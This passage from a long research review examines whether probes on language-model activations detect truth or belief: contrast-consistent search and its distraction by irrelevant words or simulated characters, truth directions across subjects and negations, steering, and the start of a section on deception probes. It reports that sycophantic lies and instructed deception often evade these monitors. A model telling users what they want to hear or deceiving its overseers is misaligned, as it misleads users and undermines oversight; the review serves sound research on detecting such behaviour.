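The two theorems prove that these probes exist as functions, but not which ones training will find. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't represent a rule that the activations don't encode in a suitable form. Even among the rules it can represent, training may favour some over others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The theorems do rule out the argument that a probe must have found truth because its loss is low.

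### How an irrelevant word gets into the contrast

A linear probe can pick up "Banana" even though the word is the same in both halves of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, which is easiest to see with plus and minus signs. Let a be +1 if the text ends in the answer "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". Let r be +1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana".

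Normalisation removes a, and r can't separate the two halves because it has the same value in both. But the product a·r equals r in one half and −r in the other, so it separates them. If a model stores this combination along a separate direction, that direction will have a low CCS loss. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do store such combinations, even for features that are barely related.

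Truth has the same form. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the text is true when a·s = +1. So CCS could find either of two products, and it will tend to find the one that varies more in the activations.

### Five experiments with 50 seeds

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a left-to-right model from 2022. They compared CCS with the principal-component method and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had run ten and kept the one with the lowest loss.

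**Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each IMDB prompt. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, k-means and the principal component on sentiment fell from a high level to about 50%. The principal component and k-means separated the two words instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. Results on other data were mixed. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick a text's topic, the principal component and k-means still found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, but some of its CCS probes also learned the word.

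In one experiment, the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was clear after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. The prompt also said that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, which strongly suggests that her answer comes next.

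In the DBpedia version, Alice's opinion is implied by her answers to a few example questions. She is an anti-capitalist and gives the wrong answer whenever the right one is "company", but her answer to the final question isn't shown. On company questions, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give, though the same probes did well on other topics. The principal component and k-means stayed accurate on company questions, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL.

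On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, the three methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it also introduced a "Professor Smith". The differences between prompts were less systematic on the T5 models, and the methods were mostly at chance on T5-11B. Burns and colleagues had found that CCS was less sensitive to wording than the model's own answers, with a spread of 3.2 points compared with 6.1, but they averaged over different datasets and wordings.

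**Agreement between methods.** CCS and the principal component gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues take the extra agreement as evidence that the consistency loss contributes little, as Emmons had argued. This evidence is weak by itself, because any two methods will agree more often than independent ones if the same questions are hard for both.

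The most worrying results are the two-peaked ones, from the random words and the implied opinion. All 50 probes used the same model, texts and activations, so only their starting weights determined whether they found the correct answer or something else. Averaging their accuracy would hide this. If half of the probes are 95% accurate and the other half 5%, the average is 50%, which looks like guessing even though every probe has found a clear feature.

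Keeping only the run with the lowest loss wouldn't solve the problem, because that run's probe corresponds to whichever feature separates the pairs most cleanly, which could be "Banana" or "Shed".

### Repeating the experiments on smaller models

Laurito and colleagues repeated most of these experiments while testing a repair called cluster normalisation, mainly on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, with 50 probes per setting. The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels a·r because it has opposite signs in the two halves, but leaves r. A clustering algorithm can then sort the pairs into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group without labels. Within the "Shed" group, a·r is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so normalising each group separately removes it. Normalising doesn't remove truth, because truth still varies within each group.

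The table gives average accuracies on IMDB in percent, measured against the real sentiment.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS, repaired | Principal component | Principal component, repaired | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy, but in the stated-opinion test it made CCS worse on Phi-2, one of the six models. It could also fail because the pair average contains s, the sentiment of the review itself, as well as r. If the algorithm happened to group the reviews by sentiment, normalising each group would remove truth in the same way. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the averages containing no information related to knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice.

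As a replication, the results are mixed:

- The random-word result held up. Without the repair, CCS was close to guessing.
- Alice's stated opinion also brought CCS down to near-guessing on Mistral-7B, but only a few of the probes predicted her opinion. On other models her opinion was often a distraction, though less so than in the original experiment.
- The implied-opinion result did not replicate on any of the three models they tried. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on company questions, and none came close to the 0% that would mean they followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model represents her implied opinion less clearly than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but they didn't test a model of that size.
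- On TruthfulQA, accuracy varied too much between probes to support a conclusion. They also thought many of the questions were ambiguous, so they switched to a dataset called CommonClaim. There, CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with Professor Smith.

A supervised probe scored 81% with all three CommonClaim prompts. This strengthens the wording result, because it suggests that about as much information about truth was available with each prompt and that the wording affected whether CCS could find it. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference here.

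The failed replication also includes a result in favour of CCS. Alice's examples reduced the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own output on company questions from 96% to 39%, yet most of the CCS probes still found the right topic. Burns and colleagues had reported something similar when they put absurd answers before the questions, though this badly affected only one model's output. So CCS can recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give, but it is difficult to know when it has done so.

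### The model's knowledge or a character's?

Farquhar and colleagues see a deeper problem that removing distracting words would not fix. Language models learn to predict text by many people, so they probably represent what those people believe. Suppose a model is continuing a story whose narrator thinks the earth is flat. The narrator accepts "The earth is flat" and rejects "The earth is not flat", so these beliefs are as consistent as the model's own knowledge. More demanding logical tests, such as checking statements joined by "and", may not help, because a character's beliefs can pass those too. This is an identification problem, meaning that several features fit the requirements equally well and nothing in the method determines which one is the model's knowledge.

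The experiments with Alice show that something like this can happen, but they don't prove that the probes detect a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a probe would give the same results in the stated-opinion test if it only checked whether Alice's word matched the final answer. That explanation doesn't work for the implied-opinion test, since Alice hasn't answered the final question, but that test failed to replicate on smaller models.

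Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 25 = 58. The researchers know both the correct answer and the "Bob" answer, so they can check which one a probe's output matches.

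In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much of a performance gap it closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Probe | Training questions | Share recovered |
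|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Logistic regression without contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Principal component | All | 36% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

A share of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so CCS tracked the truth to some extent even when the model was giving Bob's answers. CCS probes also rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, while supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers. This is evidence against the idea that CCS usually tracks whichever character is speaking. Mallen and colleagues consider the fact that CCS probes rarely switch to be the method's most useful property.

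However, the 54% comes from training on questions that people could have labelled. CCS avoids labels so that it can be trained on questions people can't answer, and when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%. It was also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% with a single wording and nothing with a mixture of wordings. On the same contrast pairs, logistic regression fell only from 87% to 83%, and a supervised mean-difference probe from 87% to 71%. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement is factually correct brought CCS back up to 52%.

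Bob may also be easy to ignore, because the models learned his mistakes in a short round of fine-tuning and those mistakes follow one simple rule in each dataset. A model could represent a viewpoint that appears in millions of web pages much more strongly than Bob's.

### Three replies to the criticism

One objection is that the distractions are artificial, since no real dataset has "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every text. Farquhar and colleagues agreed about the random words, which is why they moved on to opinions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods on data that already contained a competing feature. One dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements checked by PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt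 asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was correct, the predictions of CCS and nearly all the other methods matched political leaning better than they matched correctness.

They also added distractions to school maths problems. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Irrelevant features therefore don't always lower accuracy, but prominent ones can, and people may not know which features are prominent for a model.

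In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. If the scores measured knowledge, those judgements should score in the middle. With Llama 3.1 70B, all the methods gave about as confident scores to the value judgements as to the maths, even when they ranked the maths solutions well. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture isn't very realistic, and that some methods simply distinguished the two kinds of text.

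Methods that don't use probes can have the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model, instead of using its activations. In a deliberately impossible test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but didn't tell the model this. The method did no better than guessing. This preference was arbitrary, but a model's knowledge may be just as hard to single out if something else in the data is more prominent.

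Burns suggested another approach in 2022: if only a few features are as consistent as truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model may represent many groups and people. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvector method produces a ranked list, and on COPA the second direction, not the first, tracked the correct answer. But they identified that direction by comparing its predictions with known answers, which wouldn't be available for questions people can't answer.

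Canavan and colleagues tried to get around this by using easy questions with known answers to weight the directions. They gave more weight to those of up to 256 principal components or random probes that did well at judging which of two numbers is larger. They also trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy examples. These combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably across their tests.

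Contrast pairs may still be useful even if CCS isn't. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and results from the quirky models support it. Logistic regression recovered 75% of the gap with contrast pairs and 68% without them. But this supports using contrast pairs with labels, and the original aim was to do without labels.

### CCS scores as evidence of belief in 2026

Some researchers still treat CCS scores as a model's beliefs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) describes CCS as a way to reveal "latent beliefs" and uses it to examine how 16 models represent harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The paper cites the criticism by Farquhar and colleagues, but its method, polarity-aware CCS, doesn't fix the problem, because it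 trains an ordinary CCS probe and then measures how consistent the probe's scores are.

Each pair of statements gives four scores, because the probe reads both the safe and the harmful statement with "Yes" and with "No" at the end. One of the two new measures, the contradiction index, is

p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

One measure is high when the probe accepts both the safe and the harmful statement, or rejects both. The other, polar consistency, is zero when accepting the safe statement gets the same score as rejecting the harmful one, and rejecting the safe statement gets the same score as accepting the harmful one.

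Sadiekh and colleagues ran a sensible control, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs that differ only by that word. On the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of 0.07 between two ways of writing the real pairs. They conclude that the scores reflect "truly encoded latent knowledge".

The control suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of "not", but not that they detect what the model believes. Suppose a probe detects only whether a text endorses something harmful. It would give 1 to "Yes" after a safe statement and to "No" after a harmful one, and 0 to the other two texts. Its contradiction index would be 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and its polar consistency would also be 0, both ideal. A probe for the model's beliefs would get the same scores if the model believed every safe statement and no harmful one. Telling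 the two probes apart would require statements that are unpleasant but true, or pleasant but false.

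## Is there a truth direction that holds across subjects and models?

CCS works without labels, so it can pick out whatever yes-or-no feature is most prominent. Labelled statements give a probe a clearer target, and since 2023 several teams have reported finding a truth direction with probes trained on them. People often conflate three claims about these results: that a linear probe can tell true statements from false ones, that a single direction does this for every subject and every kind of sentence, and, most boldly, that the direction shows what the model believes. Later tests support the first claim, at least for facts that a model can recall. They also show that one direction works for many kinds of simple statement but not for every task, and they leave the claim about belief unproven.

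### Azaria and Mitchell's probe and the word "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported one of the first such results. Its probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear classifier. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell took activations from five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, trained the probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), an overview of persuasion and deception by language models, reports 71% accuracy for the probe and 53% for asking the model itself with five worked examples in the prompt.

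A probe that works on a new topic may still depend on how the statements are worded. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They repeated the experiments of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, then tried the probes on negated statements such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." The probes failed, and according to Schouten, Bloem and colleagues in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), they failed even when the training data included negated statements.

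Judging "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" takes the same knowledge as judging the version without "not". A probe that gets only one of them right is probably tracking something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann also raised the possibility that a probe might track what people commonly believe, which is harder to test.

### Marks and Tegmark's cleaner statements

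Marks and Tegmark thought some of the earlier datasets were too confusing to settle the question, so they wrote simpler ones. Every statement in a dataset follows the same template, so the statements differ in little besides whether they are true. The templates differ a lot between datasets.

| Dataset | Example or template |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." |
| Translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." |
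| Comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." |
| Negations | The city and translation statements with "not" |
| Compounds | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" |

The negated statements also help distinguish probes that detect truth from probes that detect probable text, since true statements tend to be probable. Among the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. This helps explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets.

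Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations. In the 13B and 70B models, accuracy was over 95% with every probing method they used. The two datasets share no vocabulary or subject, so this is good evidence that the probes do more than recognise topics. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model.

The truth directions for different kinds of statements didn't always line up. In the 13B model of the LLaMA-2 family, released in 2023, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the two types shared a direction. The directions for city statements and their negations were also opposite in the early layers of the 13B model, then at right angles, and lined up only in later layers.

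### One direction for truth and another that flips

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the opposite directions might come from a feature such as "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, which correlates with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, developed this kind of explanation into a model with two directions. One separates true from false in all statements. The other also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated.

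Suppose that each activation, after subtracting the overall average, is

activation = t·G + t·s·P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general direction and P is the one that depends on polarity. Let G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2).

If we train only on affirmative statements, the average activation is (1, 2) for the true ones and (−1, −2) for the false ones, so the mean-difference direction is (2, 4). If we train on both affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinates cancel out in the averages and the direction is (2, 0).

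| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin is the capital of Germany" (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| "Berlin is the capital of France" (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| "Berlin is not the capital of France" (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements labels every true negated statement false and every false one true, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0. Training on both kinds of statement fixes the problem.

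How badly a probe fails depends on the relative lengths of the two directions. With P = (0, 1), the affirmative-only direction is (2, 2) and both negated statements score 0, so the probe does no better than guessing on them. With P = (0, 0.5), the direction is (2, 1). The true negated statement then scores 1.5 and the false one scores −1.5, so the probe transfers.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier they built on the general direction distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A reader commenting on a forum summary of *Truth is universal* asked whether the general direction is a single feature or a mixture of features that might not occur together in new kinds of text. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule out a mixture, because they couldn't test every kind of text, but that the direction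 had generalized to new topics, statement types and end punctuation.

The model explains why a probe fails when its training data contains no negations. It doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even though their training data included negations, since a linear probe should then find G. One possible reason is that some language models barely have a general direction.

### Does the failure come from the probe or from the model?

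In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalization by truth probes to the model being probed. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, in eight models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
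| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference, and the probes included a neural network of the type Azaria and Mitchell had used. Every probe failed on Llama-2-7B, one of the two models they had tested. The threshold for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

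Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed that the choice of layer can greatly affect the results. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on city statements classified other city statements almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated city statements, the reversal shown in the Berlin table. In the middle layers, they classified the negated statements well.

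Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. They conclude that the model represents truth with this two-dimensional structure only at one stage of its processing. This agrees with what Marks and Tegmark had seen across the layers of the older 13B model.

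The choice of layer also complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong and transfer to negations should be about as likely to fail as to succeed. At a later layer, transfer might have succeeded on all six topics. So some of the improvement they attribute to more capable models could come from the choice of layer, though the 70B models may still be better.

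The number of truth directions may not be fixed at two either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) extends the work of Bürger and colleagues to small language models and reports that the dimensionality of truth depends on what the model knows.

### Facts a model can recall and answers it has to compute

To test whether a probe could produce a truth direction from activations that don't contain one, Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. On statements about classes of animals, the four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all of them with the trained weights. The probes' ability to separate true from false statements therefore comes from what the model learned in training. For simple facts, the claim that a linear probe can read truth is well supported. Several teams have found that it can in different model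 families, using their own code and partly the same statements.

Poulis and colleagues looked for the point where a truth direction stops holding. They wrote statements about city locations or arithmetic that take more and more steps to check, and tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Statement | Can a probe trained on this kind of statement separate true from false? |
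|---|---|
| A city is in a country | Almost perfectly, from layer 4 |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | Almost perfectly, in early to middle layers |
| Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Partly, in late layers (AUROC 0.82) |
| 37 + 15 = 52 | Well, in late layers |
| (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Poorly, with true and false mixed together |

The counting task was easy with lists of only two cities, but the model can solve that version by checking two facts without counting. A probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than guessing. Performance began to drop with lists of three.

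For probes trained on arithmetic, the number of operations affected transfer more than the subject did. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements but did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

The model may work out the answer and store its truth value in a form that these probes miss, or it may not have worked out the answer by the end of the statement, leaving no truth value to find. Poulis and colleagues argue against the second explanation for lists of five, because a probe trained on that task reaches 0.82. But they didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so we don't know how often the model could count the cities correctly. The harder statements are also longer. All four models are small ones from 2024, well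 behind current models at arithmetic, so the point of failure may be different in newer ones.

### How far does one direction carry?

Some results from outside the original datasets support the claim that a single direction serves every subject. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe transferred, although statements with "or" were harder on three topics. They also tested the probes on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where they sampled 20 answers per question from the model. They describe the transfer to question answering as effective, but Poulis and colleagues, summarising the same results, call it weaker than the transfer to logical forms.

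Other changes hurt more:

- In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, among others, and tested it on altered versions of the statements. Probes proved more fragile than earlier work had suggested, even though they had mixed all the topics together in training and hadn't held one out.
- Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, and poor transfer to longer ones.
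- Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Probes trained on the bare statements then lost much of their accuracy at some layers, and for simple facts the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles.
- Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied directions that separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. These depended on the task and failed to transfer.

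As with Roger's 20 CCS probes, right angles don't prove that two probes have nothing in common. Take two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, the second number hardly affects either score, and the probes will sort nearly all statements the same way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by how much the activations vary:

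weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For the two probes above it is 0.9998. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. That is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. But it does mean that low ordinary cosines, in any of these papers, are weak evidence for separate kinds of truth.

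Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from late 2024, with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical or unethical acts. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four, but they failed on answers that the model had changed to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the data, including those answers, worked on all of it.

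The paper concludes that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist. The evidence for the narrow ones comes from new probes trained after the directions shared between domains were removed. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

The probe that works across subjects is weaker evidence of a shared truth direction than it may seem, because it can combine a separate direction for each subject. Suppose true and false statements about history have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about chemistry have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two subjects share no truth direction, yet a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four correctly. It would be useless for a third subject whose true and false statements differ only along a third direction. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing why their general direction has so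 little effect on the model's answers.

A better test is to train a probe on many tasks and try it on one left out of training. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets and found that more varied training data improved transfer to other tasks, while the number of examples mattered less. This supports the view that the direction is at least broad. The evidence suggests that one direction can cover most short factual claims, but nobody can assume it covers a new task without testing it.

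### The dispute over sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Then they asked again, adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. They paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer despite seeing the same question and biography.

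Post-training seems to make sycophantic replies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on these replies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the model's representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood.

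The label may be wrong, though, because a preference for answer A from someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence for A. A model that switches to A may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case a perfect belief probe would correctly not classify the reply as a lie.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the idea that sycophancy and other falsehoods work differently. Pandey looked at attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in twelve models from five companies. In each model, between 40% and 87% of the heads that responded most to a user's false belief were also among those that responded most to a false statement. Probes trained to tell whether the user was wrong also transferred to true and false statements:

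| Model | AUROC on true and false statements |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 |

Pandey argues that the earlier failure occurred because ordinary probes overfit to features of one task, while mean-difference directions capture what the tasks share. In a different paper, Genadi and colleagues had found little overlap between sycophancy and truth directions, which Pandey attributes to prompt format. Pandey avoided that problem by using the same template for both tasks.

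The explanation doesn't fit Pandey's experiment very well. An appendix describes the probes in the table as logistic regressions on the full activations, the kind that supposedly overfits. The mean-difference directions for the two tasks align better than chance, but sometimes only slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B their cosine was 0.44, and shuffling the labels gave 0.38 or more in 5% of runs.

More importantly, the two teams measured different things. Pandey labeled whether the user's claim was wrong and probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, so the probe can score well whether the model then agrees or objects. Ying and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the reply and labeled whether the model had given in. A model could easily represent the user's error along a general truth direction and its own giving in somewhere else. Pandey's results make it likely that many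 models represent the user's error, but they don't overturn the finding that a truth probe misses sycophantic replies. That would require a test on replies, using Ying and colleagues' labels.

### What happens when you move the activations?

Marks and Tegmark first had to find where in the model to intervene. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and pasted in the saved activations one at a time. The model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answer changed when they pasted activations at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token before the answer. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as representing its truth value.

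Here they added the mean-difference directions from the first section, or subtracted them to make true statements look false. All the test statements were translations from Spanish. An effect of 1 again means a complete switch.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
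| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction derived from statements about the sizes of numbers can thus change whether the model labels a Spanish translation true or false. This is the best evidence that the direction affects the model's output and isn't just something a probe can read. The fourth row is puzzling, though, because adding "smaller than" statements to the 13B model's training data for the probe made the probe more accurate on the translations but the intervention much weaker. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text does nearly as well as some truth directions on false statements, but it is clearly worse at making true statements look false in the 70B model.

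Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing how a model represents a premise also changes how it represents a hypothesis that follows it. They used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one example, the premise says that a picture shows four children playing in water, and the hypothesis says that the children are wet. They moved the premise's activation along the truth direction and checked whether the hypothesis moved as logic requires. Their results suggest that the model relies partly on this direction to get from premise to conclusion. Because they measured the hypothesis with the same direction, the results are evidence about the model's internal steps, not its output.

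Outside true-or-false labelling, the effects so far are small. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

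### Is the direction the model's belief?

To count as a belief, what a probe reads should change in response to relevant evidence but not irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues found that putting a relevant premise before a statement did change its probe score, but premises that were about something else or made of random characters could change it too. How often these irrelevant premises changed the score depended on the layer, the model and the data.

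When a text makes a false claim that bears on the next sentence, the probe's score for that sentence would depend on whether the model treats the claim as true within the passage or still represents it as false. A probe that follows the passage measures whether a sentence is true according to the text, not whether the model itself represents it as true. Such a probe is useful for tasks like checking whether a summary matches its source.

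The other possible explanation is that the direction tracks common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, such as that Toronto is in Canada, so that the model would know the answers. They acknowledge that this leaves them unable to separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The later tests of negation, compounds and counting use the same sort of fact, so they have the same limitation. A probe trained on the fictional statements also transfers to empirical facts. People don't literally believe that Frodo carried a ring, so the shared direction may be closer to "this fits what people write on the subject".

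Probes and outputs can also disagree, which leaves it unclear which one reflects the model's belief. Kevin Liu and colleagues catalogued such cases in 2023 and, according to Poulis and colleagues, often found the probes better calibrated where the model's output was uncertain. That favours the probe as a source of correct answers. But when Long and colleagues (2025) explicitly told models to deceive, the probes tracked the instructed answer rather than the true one, according to Ying and colleagues. A direction that changes with instructions is a poor candidate for the model's underlying belief.

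## Have probes for lying and deception held up?

The truth probes in the last section were mostly applied to statements written by researchers. A deception probe is applied to the model's own replies, and should flag those in which the model says something it believes to be false or tries to mislead someone. These probes do well on the kinds of lie they were built for. On other kinds, several have done no better than guessing, and some have rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Many of the tests have doubtful labels, so it's hard to say exactly how bad the probes are.

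### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

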